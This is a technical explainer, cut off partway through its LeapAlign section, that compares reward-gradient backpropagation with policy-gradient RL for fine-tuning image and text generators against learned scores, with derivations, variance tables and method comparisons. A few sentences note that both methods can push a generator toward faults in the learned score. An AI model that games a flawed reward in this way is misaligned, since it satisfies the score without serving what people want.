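# Training generators with the gradient of a learned score or with reinforcement learning on scalar rewards

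## What are the two ways of training a generator against a learned score?

A generator is a model that turns a prompt and random noise into an output, such as an image, speech or text. Pretraining fits it to a large collection of examples, which is not quite the same as fitting it to what people want. Developers therefore often train it further against a learned score, a neural network r(x) that rates an output x and that many papers call a reward model. They can do this in two ways. Reward-gradient training takes the derivative of the score with respect to the output and propagates it back through the generator to update its weights. Scalar-reward reinforcement learning (RL) uses only the number r(x) and makes high-scoring outputs more likely. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) divides current work on image generators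 in the same way, calling the two approaches "direct reward backpropagation" and "policy-gradient methods".

### One update, carried out both ways

Two 2023 papers trained the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 1.4 against the same learned score, the LAION aesthetic predictor. The predictor is a linear model on top of CLIP embeddings (lists of numbers with which the vision model CLIP summarises an image), fitted to 176,000 human ratings on a scale from 1 to 10. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues) used scalar-reward RL, and *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues) used reward-gradient training. Both used the same 45 prompts, each the name of a common animal.

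Suppose the prompt is "horse". With either method, the sampler draws random noise, removes it in 50 denoising steps and decodes the result into a 512-by-512-pixel picture. The predictor then returns a score of, say, 5.6.

Reward-gradient training now computes, for each of the 786,432 colour values in the picture, how much the rating would rise if that value rose slightly. Training changes the generator's weights rather than the picture, so backpropagation uses these rates to work out how each weight affects the rating. A neural network is a long chain of simple operations, and for each one it is easy to calculate how a small change in the input alters the output. Backpropagation applies the chain rule of calculus, multiplying these local rates together from the end of the chain to its beginning, and gets the effect of every weight in one backward pass. Here the chain runs from the rating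 through CLIP, the image decoder and the denoising steps to the generator's weights, which then move a small distance in the direction that raises the rating. *ImageReFL* (2025) writes the loss as the learned score with a minus sign in front.

Scalar-reward RL uses only the score of 5.6, not how the predictor arrived at it. A single score is hard to interpret on its own, so the usual practice is to generate more pictures and compare. If they average 5.2, this horse has an advantage of 0.4. In the sampler that Black and colleagues used, every denoising step includes a random draw from a Gaussian distribution, and the probability density of each draw is easy to calculate. The update shifts the weights so that the draws that led to this horse become slightly more probable and those that led to below-average pictures become less probable. This method also uses backpropagation to compute how the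 weights affect those probabilities, but only within the generator, so the predictor can be a black box or a person. The drawback is that the score doesn't show which parts of the picture were good, such as the mane or the sky.

Clark and colleagues object that RL "discards useful information" whenever the learned score has a derivative. RL does discard the derivative, but the derivative is useful only if it points towards better pictures and not merely towards higher ratings. Because the score is a fallible predictor, only experiments can show whether it does.

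### The objective they share

Both teams aim to maximise the same quantity, the expected learned score over prompts and random noise. Clark and colleagues write it as an average over the noise that goes into the sampler, treating the picture as a function of noise and weights. Black and colleagues write it as an average over the pictures that come out, treating the generator as a probability distribution. The two averages are equal, but the first form makes it natural to differentiate through the picture, and the second to differentiate the picture's probability.

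Many formulations also subtract a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the model before training:

J(θ) = E[r(x, c)] − β · KL(p_θ ‖ p_pre)

Here c is the prompt, θ is the generator's weights, p_θ is the distribution of its outputs, and p_pre is the distribution before this stage of training. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) term is the average of log[p_θ(x|c) / p_pre(x|c)] over outputs of the current generator. It is zero when the distributions match, and β sets the strength of this penalty. *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) gives this objective for image models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) had used it for text. It lists several purposes for the penalty, including keeping outputs varied and holding the generator in the region where the learned score is still valid. In its story-continuation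 tasks, people judged only the style, and the penalty preserved coherence and topic.

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, a tutorial by Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), gives the exact solution to the objective, which is the old distribution with every output reweighted by exp(r(x)/β). With β = 1, scoring one point higher than another image raises an image's relative probability by a factor of 2.7. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. Without any penalty, the optimal generator produces only the highest-scoring output for each prompt, so optimizing the score alone favors a loss of variety with either training method.

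For a diffusion model, the probability of a finished image is intractable, so Uehara and colleagues sum a KL term over the denoising steps. When the steps are Gaussian with the same fixed variance, each term is the squared distance between the old and new models' predicted means, divided by twice that variance. They show that the stepwise problem has the same solution as the original one. Both ways of training can omit the KL penalty, as Clark and colleagues and Black and colleagues do in their basic objectives. A comparison that applies the penalty to only one method is therefore partly a test of the penalty.

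### How a network learns to score

The LAION predictor was trained on absolute ratings. Comparisons are more common as training data, because people find it hard to give consistent, fine-grained ratings. Ziegler and colleagues noticed this difficulty in early trials, and found on synthetic tasks that comparisons were almost as useful as numerical ratings.

The procedure starts with several outputs for the same prompt. A person picks the best, and training adjusts the network until its numbers would make the recorded choices likely. The standard link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, under which a person prefers output A to output B with probability

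1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

A gap of one point means a 73% chance of preferring A, and a gap of two points means 88%. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes fitting the network by minimising the negative log-likelihood of the choices. Only differences between scores affect the probabilities, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ziegler and colleagues offered people four options at a time and used the corresponding four-way formula. They rescaled their learned score to mean 0 and variance 1 on the original model's outputs.

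They used 5,000 such choices for tasks about style and 60,000 for summarisation. The choices were noisy. On four-way comparisons for sentiment and for one of the summarisation datasets, the researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, where random guessing would give 25%. The learned score also depends on which outputs people compared. As training changes the generator, the network has to rate outputs unlike those in its data, so for summarisation Ziegler and colleagues had to keep collecting new comparisons during training.

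Image scores such as PickScore and Human Preference Score v2 are built the same way, from pairs of images for one prompt. Newer designs are more elaborate. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) asks a vision-language model about each rule in a list, takes the probability that it answers "yes", and sums these probabilities using weights fitted to human preferences. Although a neural network produces each probability, the generator's training uses only the total, so the method is scalar-reward RL.

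### How generators sample, and why it matters

Diffusion models learn by undoing damage. Training adds noise to real images and fits a network to remove it. Sampling then starts from pure noise and applies the network again and again until a clean image is left; Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*, give an account for beginners. Flow matching is a close relative. In the version that Wang and colleagues use, a straight line joins a clean image x₀ to a noise sample ε:

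x_t = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε

The network learns to predict the velocity along this line, ε − x₀. The sampler starts at t = 1 and moves to t = 0 in steps, each time subtracting the predicted velocity times the step size. Models of both kinds often work on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder expands at the end.

All of these operations are differentiable. With the starting noise held fixed, a tiny change in the weights causes a tiny change in the finished image, so we can compute the gradient of the learned score with respect to the weights. This still works with fresh randomness at each step, as long as it is Gaussian, because the sampler can write each draw as a mean plus a standard deviation times a standard normal random number, and the mean and standard deviation are differentiable.

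Most text generators instead produce text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (50,257 in the GPT-2 model of Ziegler and colleagues), the sampler draws one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

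Drawing a discrete token prevents the derivative of the learned score from reaching the generator's weights. Suppose a small change in the weights raises the probability of "horse" from 0.300 to 0.301. With the same random number, the sampler will almost always draw the same token as before, and will occasionally jump to a different one. The derivative of the drawn token with respect to the weights is therefore zero wherever it exists. One workaround is Gumbel-softmax, a differentiable approximation to the draw. Scalar-reward RL doesn't need a workaround, because the probability of "horse" is itself a smooth function of the weights. *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) notes that the estimator behind RL applies to both discrete and continuous variables.

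It matters whether the output is discrete, not whether it is text. Lamba and colleagues describe masked diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens in parallel over several denoising steps but still have to choose tokens. They also describe older systems that denoise continuous word vectors. RL requires a sampler that makes random choices with calculable probabilities. A standard flow-matching sampler is deterministic after the initial noise, so policy-gradient methods first convert it into one with random steps.

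### A short history

The scalar method is the older of the two ways to learn from a reward. In *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, Williams (1992) introduced REINFORCE, a family of algorithms in which every unit of a network receives the same single reward and adjusts itself according to how its own random variations correlate with that reward. He contrasted this with backpropagation, which uses knowledge of how the units affect one another. Williams also showed how to differentiate through a Gaussian draw, but warned that no such relation holds in general for a yes/no draw.

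In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) used the output of a discriminator as a differentiable loss for training a generator. The discriminator is a network that estimates the probability that a sample came from real data, and it was trained alongside the generator. The generator received no real data directly and learned only from gradients passed back through the discriminator. Goodfellow and colleagues kept retraining the discriminator as the generator improved, whereas most later work keeps the learned score frozen, so its faults are not corrected during training.

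Human judgement entered generator training through RL. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an agent acted while people compared short clips of its behaviour and a network learned a reward from the comparisons. Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to a language model with 774 million parameters, using the policy-gradient method PPO. RL was a natural fit for text because tokens are discrete.

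Researchers began applying both approaches to diffusion models in 2023. Black and colleagues published DDPO, an RL method, in May. In September, Clark and colleagues published DRaFT, which sends the gradient of the learned score back through the sampling steps. ReFL, an earlier reward-gradient method, sent it back through only a single late step. Also in 2023, Fan and Lee trained a diffusion sampler by policy gradient with a GAN-like discriminator as the reward. They used only the discriminator's scalar output, whereas GANs in 2014 had used the discriminator as a differentiable loss.

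### The name "score function"

In the literature, "score function" has two meanings, both of them derivatives rather than ratings of outputs. In statistics, it is the derivative of a sample's log-probability with respect to the distribution's parameters, as *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) defines it. In work on diffusion models, it is the derivative of the log-density with respect to the noisy image, which *Generative Diffusion Modeling* (Ding and Jin, 2024) calls a fundamental component of such models.

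REINFORCE is also commonly called the score-function estimator, after the statistical meaning of "score". This name can mislead newcomers, because REINFORCE does not differentiate the learned score. Another established name, "likelihood-ratio estimator", avoids the confusion. Reward-gradient training, which does differentiate the learned score, relies on the pathwise estimator. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) lists "stochastic backpropagation" and "infinitesimal perturbation analysis" among the pathwise estimator's other names.

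## What does each way learn from one scored sample?

Both training methods need the gradient of the expected learned score, J(θ) = E[r(x)]. The formulas below leave out the prompt and the KL penalty. The expectation is over every output the generator could produce, which is far too many to score, so both methods estimate the gradient from samples. An estimator is unbiased if its average over many repetitions equals the true gradient. Its variance measures how much individual estimates spread around that average, and lower variance allows fewer, larger training steps.

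### The pathwise estimator

Write the sampler as a function x = g(θ, ε), where ε stands for all the random numbers that go into it. Their distribution p(ε) does not depend on the weights θ, so θ appears only inside the learned score:

J(θ) = ∫ p(ε) · r(g(θ, ε)) dε

dJ/dθ = ∫ p(ε) · d/dθ r(g(θ, ε)) dε

dJ/dθ = E[(dx/dθ) · dr/dx]

The second line moves the derivative inside the integral, and the third applies the chain rule. For a picture, dr/dx holds the effect of each colour value on the rating, and dx/dθ holds the effect of each weight on each colour value. Averaging their product over several draws of ε estimates the derivative, and even a single draw gives an unbiased estimate.

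Only the step from the first line to the second can fail. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* gives the main condition, which is that for every fixed ε, r(g(θ, ε)) must be continuous in θ and differentiable almost everywhere. Networks built from standard layers satisfy this, even if they have kinks, but a score that jumps, such as a count of objects, does not. The derivation never uses the probability of x, so the pathwise estimator also works for generators whose output probabilities can't be calculated, such as GANs.

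### The likelihood-ratio estimator

In the other derivation, θ appears only in the probabilities p(x; θ) of the outputs:

J(θ) = ∫ p(x; θ) · r(x) dx

dJ/dθ = ∫ r(x) · dp(x; θ)/dθ dx

dJ/dθ = ∫ r(x) · p(x; θ) · d log p(x; θ)/dθ dx

dJ/dθ = E[r(x) · d log p(x; θ)/dθ]

The third line uses the rule that the derivative of log p is the derivative of p divided by p. This step turns the integral back into an average over samples, which makes the formula usable. None of the four lines differentiates the learned score.

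Probabilities always add up to 1, so the average of d log p/dθ is the derivative of 1, which is zero. Subtracting a constant b from the score therefore leaves the expected estimate unchanged:

dJ/dθ = E[(r(x) − b) · d log p(x; θ)/dθ]

The constant b is the baseline, and r(x) − b is the advantage. The baseline may depend on the prompt, or on anything else that the random draw does not influence. In practice, b is often the average score of a group of N samples that includes x. Including x breaks this rule and multiplies the expected estimate by (N − 1)/N, but it doesn't change the estimate's expected direction.

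The learned score can be any function with a finite average, even one with jumps. The conditions for unbiasedness mostly concern the generator. Its probabilities must vary smoothly with θ, and the set of possible outputs must not depend on θ. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* gives an example in which the estimator fails. Let x be uniform between 0 and θ, and let r(x) = x. The average score is θ/2, so the true gradient is 1/2. The density is 1/θ, so its log has derivative −1/θ and the estimator averages −1/2, which has the wrong sign. Raising θ makes higher outputs possible, but the existing samples contain none of them. Gaussian noise avoids this problem because it gives every output a positive density.

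### Why the two agree on average

When both sets of conditions hold, both formulas equal dJ/dθ, so they must equal each other. It is still odd that ratings alone can reproduce an average of slopes. The case of additive noise shows how. Let x = m(θ) + u, where m is the generator's mean output and u is noise with density ν. Then

E[r(x) · d log p/dθ] = −(dm/dθ) · ∫ r(m + u) · ν′(u) du

= (dm/dθ) · ∫ r′(m + u) · ν(u) du

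= E[(dx/dθ) · dr/dx]

The second line uses integration by parts to move the derivative from the noise density to the learned score. This requires the boundary terms to vanish, as they do when the density falls to zero quickly enough. Fairbank and Alonso published this lemma in 2012, and *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) restates it to begin an account of RL on language models. Additive noise is convenient but not necessary, since *Doubly Reparameterized Gradient Estimators for Monte Carlo Objectives* (2018) proves the equality for any distribution that has a pathwise form. *A unified view of likelihood ratio and reparameterization gradients* (Parmas, 2019) connects the two estimators through the divergence theorem, a multidimensional counterpart of integration by parts.

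With Gaussian noise, each sample is the mean picture plus a random push, and the likelihood-ratio estimate is that push multiplied by the advantage. If the push brightened the sky and the rating beat the baseline, the update brightens the sky a little. Over many samples, pushes unrelated to the rating cancel, and the correlation that remains is the average slope of the rating.

With unlimited samples and the same objective, reward-gradient training and scalar-reward RL would move the weights in the same direction, even where that direction exploits a fault in the learned score. The pure estimators differ only in their noise. Practical methods depart from them, because many reward-gradient methods cut the chain of derivatives short and many RL methods limit the size of updates.

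### An example with a linear score

Let x be a d-dimensional Gaussian sample, x = θ + σε, where ε holds d independent standard normal numbers. Let the learned score be linear, r(x) = a · x + c. The true gradient is then the vector a. For the pathwise estimator, dx/dθ is the identity and dr/dx is a, so a single sample gives the exact gradient.

For the likelihood-ratio estimator, d log p/dθ is ε/σ. With the baseline r(θ), the advantage is σ(a · ε), and one sample gives

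estimate = (a · ε) ε

The average of this vector is a, as it should be. Its average squared length is (d + 2)|a|²: the component of ε along a contributes 3|a|², because the fourth power of a standard normal number averages 3, and each of the other d − 1 components contributes |a|². Subtracting |a|² for the true gradient leaves a squared error of (d + 1)|a|². Averaging N independent samples divides the error by N:

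squared error / |a|² = (d + 1)/N

With d = 1,000, the typical error falls to the size of the gradient after 1,001 samples and to a tenth of that size after 100,100.

A one-sample estimate always points along ε or directly against it, and in 1,000 dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to a. The sample gives only a · ε, the score's slope along that direction, while the pathwise estimator gives the slope along every direction at once. Averaging one-sample estimates also wastes information in the ratings. If a trainer knew the score was linear, 1,000 advantages would almost always be enough to solve for a exactly. Learned scores are not linear, so RL methods average the estimates instead.

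### What a baseline saves

Without a baseline, the estimate in this example contains an extra term, r(θ)ε/σ. This term averages zero but adds d · (r(θ)/(σ|a|))² to the relative squared error of each sample, where σ|a| is the standard deviation of the score. If the ratings average 5.2 with a standard deviation of 0.4, the squared ratio is 13² = 169, and the number of samples needed to bring the error down to the size of the gradient rises from 1,001 to 170,001. Because all the ratings are positive, each update would make every sampled picture more probable and would favor the good ones only slightly over the bad ones.

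*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* illustrates the effect with a score that is the sum of D coordinates, each averaging 0.5. The variance of the likelihood-ratio estimate grew with the square of D, mostly because the average score rises with D. Subtracting that average from the score makes the growth roughly linear.

According to *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, setting b to the average score generally reduces the variance a lot. For a single weight, the best constant is

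b = E[r(x) · s(x)²] / E[s(x)²], where s(x) = d log p(x; θ)/dθ

This is an average of the score that gives more weight to samples whose probability is sensitive to θ. In the linear Gaussian example, it equals r(θ), the baseline already in use, so choosing a different constant would not remove the factor of d + 1.

### Why real generators show a smaller gap

The relative squared error of (d + 1)/N assumes that every coordinate has its own weight. RL on images would be hopeless if this formula applied directly to a picture's 786,432 colour values, but in a real generator each weight affects many colour values together, and only noise in directions that the weights can control enters the estimate. In the extreme case where one weight shifts all 1,000 coordinates equally and the score is their average, the relative squared error is 2/N, whatever the value of d. Real generators lie between these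 two cases. Their error depends roughly on the number of independent ways in which the weights can change the output by a similar amount, and on whether the score responds to the larger of these changes.

In practice, the slope of a learned score varies across pictures and prompts, so a pathwise estimate from one sample is not exact either. This variation affects both estimators and narrows the ratio between them. Training also doesn't need an accurate gradient at every update. If the steps are small, the errors of successive unbiased estimates partly cancel, so a thousand noisy updates can make as much progress as a few precise ones.

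In diffusion models, the fresh noise at every denoising step has the opposite effect, because it increases the number of random changes that could have caused a good rating. Theory alone cannot determine which effect is larger for a given model.

### When the pathwise estimate is the noisier one

The linear score is the best case for the pathwise estimator because its slope is the same everywhere. With other scores, the comparison can change or reverse. The table gives the variance of one-sample estimates for a single Gaussian output with mean θ = 0 and variance 1, using a baseline of zero.

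| Learned score r(x) | True gradient | Pathwise variance | Likelihood-ratio variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| x² | 0 | 4 | 15 |
| sin(x) | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| sin(10x) | almost 0 | 50 | 0.50 |

The row for x² comes from Xu, Quiroz and colleagues (2018), in *Variance reduction properties of the reparameterization trick*. For a general mean μ, they find that the likelihood-ratio variance is μ⁴ + 14μ² + 15, while the pathwise variance is always 4. They explain that the pathwise estimate is 2x, whereas the likelihood-ratio estimate contains x³, which varies much more over the same range of samples. At μ = 3, the likelihood-ratio variance is 222. Using the average score as a baseline would lower it to 82, which closes much of the gap but not all of it.

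Xu and colleagues prove a more general result. If the noise is Gaussian and independent in each coordinate, and the function is quadratic, the pathwise variance never exceeds the likelihood-ratio variance for any component of the gradient. They also measured both variances on non-quadratic statistical models. For a logistic regression with two unknown coefficients and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the likelihood-ratio variance was 32,459 and the pathwise variance was 0.06. At a standard deviation of 2, the figures were 229 and 7.76. For a small neural network, they were about 2.5 × 10¹¹ and 6.6 × 10⁷. These comparisons used no baseline, which exaggerates the gap, especially when the noise is small.

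Xu and colleagues add that no such guarantee holds in general, and give sin(10x) as a counterexample. Its values stay between −1 and 1, but its slope, 10 cos(10x), swings between −10 and 10 every time x moves by about 0.3. With unit noise, the samples spread over many of these swings, so the pathwise estimator returns a large slope of nearly random sign and needs 100 times as many samples as the likelihood-ratio estimator for the same error. The positive and negative slopes almost cancel, leaving a true gradient of about 2 × 10⁻²¹, which is too small for either estimator to measure. In training, the pathwise estimate would add more noise to the weight updates than the likelihood-ratio estimate would.

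The variance of each estimator depends on the noise level as well as the function. If the standard deviation of the noise falls from 1 to 0.01, all the samples land on a nearly straight piece of the same sine wave. The pathwise variance then drops to about 0.005, and the likelihood-ratio variance rises to about 196. A score is smooth enough for the pathwise estimator if its slope changes little over the distance that the sampler's noise covers.

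*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* expresses the requirement through the Lipschitz constant, which is the score's steepest slope. The square of this constant, times a factor that depends on the sampler, bounds the pathwise variance, and the bound does not grow with the number of dimensions. This explains why the estimator does well on smooth functions of many variables, but its estimates can be very noisy when the function is steep. The survey also compared the estimators on exp(−kx²) and cos(kx), and their ranking changed as k increased and the functions became more sharply peaked. It recommends keeping learned functions smooth.

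Ordinary reward-model training does not ensure that the learned score is smooth. Fitting a network to human choices constrains its values on the pictures that people compared, but does little to constrain its slope between them. The pathwise estimator is therefore likely to have lower variance in many cases, but this is not guaranteed and must be tested for each learned score.

### How many bits does one rating carry?

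Another way to compare the methods is to count the information each sample provides. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, compares RL for language models with supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict every token of a given text. Supervised learning provides a number of bits that grows with the number of tokens. In policy-gradient training, the reward acts only through the advantage, which provides a roughly constant number of bits per episode (one complete output and its reward), however long the output is. The post concludes that when episodes contain thousands of tokens, RL absorbs about 1,000 times less information per token than supervised learning.

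Thinking Machines tested whether RL can therefore work with a small number of trainable weights. One of their runs used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers to each, so at one bit per answer the model had to learn only about 320,000 bits. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a correction to each weight matrix, built from two thin matrices. At its smallest setting, LoRA gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model about 3 million trainable parameters, and it performed as well as training all the weights.

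The result fits the argument but does not confirm the figure of one bit. Three million parameters can store far more than 320,000 bits, so the experiment shows only that RL did not need more capacity than three million parameters provide. The result also helps with the earlier question of what d means for a real generator. If the gradient's error grew with the number of trainable weights, training 8 billion of them should have gone much worse than training 3 million.

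A reward that is either right or wrong conveys at most one bit, and often far less. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a blog post, describes a toy task in which a model has to memorise a random number between 1 and N. A model that is shown the answer should need a constant number of episodes, while one that is told only "right" or "wrong" should need a number proportional to N. The post reports that 60 training runs confirmed this. With N = 1,000, a first guess is almost certain to be wrong, so the feedback conveys only about 0.011 bits on average. If the feedback were "too high" or "too low", each well-chosen guess would convey nearly a full bit, and ten guesses would be enough. The information in a binary reward thus depends on how uncertain the outcome was, and a generator that always fails or always succeeds learns almost nothing from it.

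A learned score is more finely graded than a binary reward, but stored as a 16-bit number, it can convey at most 16 bits per picture. Its derivative with respect to the picture's 786,432 colour values, stored the same way, takes up 12.6 million bits. That difference overstates the advantage of reward gradients, because those bits describe the learned score and only some of them concern what people like. The 176,000 ratings behind the LAION predictor contain at most about 585,000 bits if people gave whole numbers, and no derivative of the predictor can convey more than that about the raters' judgements. The rest of the derivative reflects what CLIP had learned before and how the network does its calculations, possibly including its mistakes.

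RL can change a generator substantially even at a low bit rate. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) calls the success of RL on language models puzzling, since a rollout of perhaps hundreds of thousands of tokens often ends in a single binary reward. Part of the explanation may be that pretraining has already supplied most of what the model needs. Twenty bits are enough to pick one behaviour out of a million that a generator can already produce, and large RL runs collect far more. Thinking Machines put the total for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero at 5.3 million bits, one for each episode. Teaching a generator something it never produces is harder, because RL can reward only what the generator samples.

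Counting bits also does not predict which estimator will be noisier. In the one-dimensional examples, the score's value and derivative are each a single number. The derivative gives a more precise estimate of the gradient for sin(x), but for sin(10x) the estimate from the value has 100 times less variance.

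## How is the score's gradient carried back through an image generator?

A diffusion model applies its weights at every denoising step before there is a picture to rate, and the pathwise estimator has to account for each use. The most direct approach is to differentiate through all the steps, as Clark and colleagues did in the basic version of DRaFT. Most later methods still generate the picture in the usual way but shorten the backward pass.

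### Backpropagation through the whole chain

Stable Diffusion works on a latent, a compressed version of the picture. Sampling starts from a latent of pure noise, x₅₀. At step t, the network predicts the noise in the current latent, and the sampler removes it to estimate the clean one:

x̂₀ = (x_t − σ_t · ε_θ(x_t)) / α_t

Here ε_θ(x_t) is the predicted noise, and the constants α_t and σ_t set the amounts of clean latent and noise at step t. Early estimates are poor, so the sampler puts most of the noise back and repeats the calculation from a slightly cleaner latent:

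x_{t−1} = α_{t−1} · x̂₀ + σ_{t−1} · ε_θ(x_t)

After 50 steps, the decoder expands x₀ into a picture and the learned score rates it.

The backward pass runs in the opposite order. Let g_t be the derivative of the rating with respect to x_t. Differentiating the learned score and the decoder gives g₀, and the chain rule then gives the others one at a time:

g_t = g_{t−1} · ∂x_{t−1}/∂x_t

The same weights act at all 50 steps, so their gradient is a sum of 50 terms:

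dr/dθ = Σ_t g_{t−1} · ∂x_{t−1}/∂θ

Each term counts only the direct effect of the weights at step t, with x_t held fixed. The step's Jacobian, ∂x_{t−1}/∂x_t, holds the effect of every value in one latent on every value in the next. Stable Diffusion's latent has 16,384 values for a 512-by-512 picture, so each Jacobian has about 268 million entries. Backpropagation multiplies g by this matrix without constructing it.

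### Fitting the chain into memory

To compute these products, backpropagation uses the activations, the intermediate values that each layer produced during the forward pass. Ordinary training stores them for one call of the network, while DRaFT would have to store them for 50.

Gradient checkpointing avoids this by storing only the latent that enters each denoising step. At each step, the backward pass reruns the network from the stored latent, uses the recomputed activations and then deletes them. Memory then holds 50 small latents and the activations of one network call. This requires an extra forward pass for every step, but the gradient is still exact.

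Clark and colleagues also trained low-rank adapters (LoRA) instead of the full weights, using rank 8 for the 45 animal prompts and rank 32 for larger runs. For a 1,000-by-1,000 weight matrix, a rank-8 adapter has 16,000 trainable entries instead of a million. LoRA mainly saves the memory that would hold the weights' gradients and the optimiser's running averages, so it complements checkpointing. The drawback is that it can only change a weight matrix by adding the product of two thin matrices.

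### Gradients that grow with the chain

Checkpointing does not address the second obstacle, which is that the gradient can grow or shrink as it passes through one Jacobian per step. Multiplying its length by 1.1 at each step makes it about 117 times as long after 50 steps, while multiplying it by 0.9 leaves only about 0.5% of the original length. Real Jacobians stretch some directions and shrink others, so the outcome depends on the model and the image.

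Clark and colleagues found that in Stable Diffusion the gradient's norm grew as they backpropagated through more sampling steps. Its direction also changed, and beyond about 30 steps it was nearly perpendicular to the gradient from the last step alone. Presumably the terms from early in sampling, which pass through the most Jacobians, had come to dominate the sum.

A common remedy is gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit. With backpropagation through all 50 steps, a limit of 0.001 made training much better than a limit of 1,000. With backpropagation through only the last step, the choice of limit made almost no difference. Clipping narrowed the gap between the two methods but didn't close it. This makes sense because clipping shrinks the whole sum by one factor, so the inflated terms still dominate it as much as before.

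*You Only Look One Step* (2025) fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a shortcut through the backward chain, and hypothesizes that the shortcut reduces gradient explosion. Most other methods cut the chain with a stop-gradient, which treats a quantity as a constant in the backward pass, but they place it at different points.

### Keeping only the last steps

DRaFT-K places a stop-gradient on the latent that enters the last K steps. The sampler still runs all 50 steps, but the gradient includes only the terms from the last K. Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2) for 10,000 updates with different values of K, and measured the same score on test prompts for animation, concept art, paintings and photographs.

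| Steps in the backward pass | Average HPSv2 |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.2695 |
| All 50 | 0.3033 |
| Last 30 | 0.3116 |
| Last 10 | 0.3431 |
| Last 5 | 0.3500 |
| Last 1 | 0.3467 |

Backpropagating through one step raised the score more than twice as much as backpropagating through all 50, and each update took less computation. Five steps did slightly better than one but required five backward passes through the network. With the LAION aesthetic predictor as the learned score, results worsened as the number of steps backpropagated through increased beyond 10.

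The exact gradient of the objective thus trained the generator worse than a small part of that gradient did. However, every variant used the same hyperparameters, which may have suited short chains better. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) reports a much smaller gap on a flow-matching model after roughly equal training time. In sampling without added noise, HPSv2 (on a scale 100 times larger) was 24.37 after training through one step, 24.06 after training through 40, and 17.89 for the original model. The harm from long chains therefore varies between set-ups, but neither experiment showed a clear benefit from the full chain on this measure.

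A gradient from the last step can change the picture a lot, even though the picture is almost finished by then, because the network uses the same weights at every step and a correction learned at the end also acts earlier. Clark and colleagues tested this by switching the trained adapters on for only part of the sampling. The adapters had to be active for at least the last 10 to 20 steps to change the pictures substantially, even though training had differentiated through only the last step. Using them early in sampling also helped.

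DRaFT-LV reduces the variance of the last step's gradient. It adds a small amount of fresh noise to the finished latent, removes it with one call of the network, and differentiates the rating of the result. It repeats this with different noise to get several gradients from one generated picture, and uses their sum for the update. With two repetitions, training was about twice as efficient as with DRaFT-1 for about 10% more computation per update, and the HPSv2 average reached 0.3536. Like DRaFT-1, the method discards all direct information about earlier steps.

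ReFL, the older method, stops sampling early. It picks a random step near the end, such as one of the last 20 of 50, and places a stop-gradient on the latent there. The network then predicts the clean latent x̂₀ in one call, and ReFL decodes this prediction and applies the learned score to it instead of to a finished picture. The gradient passes through that single call. If the chosen step is always the last one, ReFL is identical to DRaFT-1.

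ReFL trains the network at more noise levels than DRaFT-1, but its predictions are less accurate. Given a noisy latent, the network predicts the average of all the clean latents that could have produced it, and an average of many sharp images is blurred. The learned score is then applied to an image unlike those in its training data. This restricts ReFL to late steps, where the possible images differ little.

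### Reaching the early steps without the Jacobians

Early denoising steps largely determine a picture's layout, so restricting the gradient to late steps limits how much training can change it. *LeapAlign* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained with ReFL and DRaFT-LV produce pictures with layouts similar to the original model's.

*Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) introduced DRTune, which reaches early steps by moving the stop-gradient to the network's input:

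x_{t−1} = a_t · x_t + b_t · ε_θ(sg(x_t), t) + c_t · ε

Here sg is the stop-gradient, ε is fresh noise, and a_t, b_t and c_t are constants of the sampler. The latent x_t appears twice on the right, once multiplied by a constant and once inside the network. Since the stop-gradient blocks the path through the network, the Jacobian of the step reduces to a number:

g_t = a_t · g_{t−1}

The gradient can now travel from the picture to any earlier step by simple multiplication, without passing through the network at the steps between. DRTune also limits memory use by training only a subset of the steps in each update. It ends with a one-step prediction like ReFL's.

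DRTune discards the network's response to its own earlier output. Suppose a change in the weights at step 40 moves a horse slightly to the left. At steps 39 to 1, the network receives a different latent and makes different predictions, perhaps moving the horse's shadow as well. The true gradient includes all of these later changes, but DRTune's gradient treats the later predictions as if they stayed the same.

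### LeapAlign: two long steps

LeapAlign keeps one of these reactions. It applies to flow-matching models, whose samplers move from t = 1 to t = 0 along a nearly straight path. From the latent at any time k, a single call of the velocity network v_θ can therefore estimate the latent at any later stage of sampling, j < k:

x̂_j = x_k − (k − j) · v_θ(x_k)

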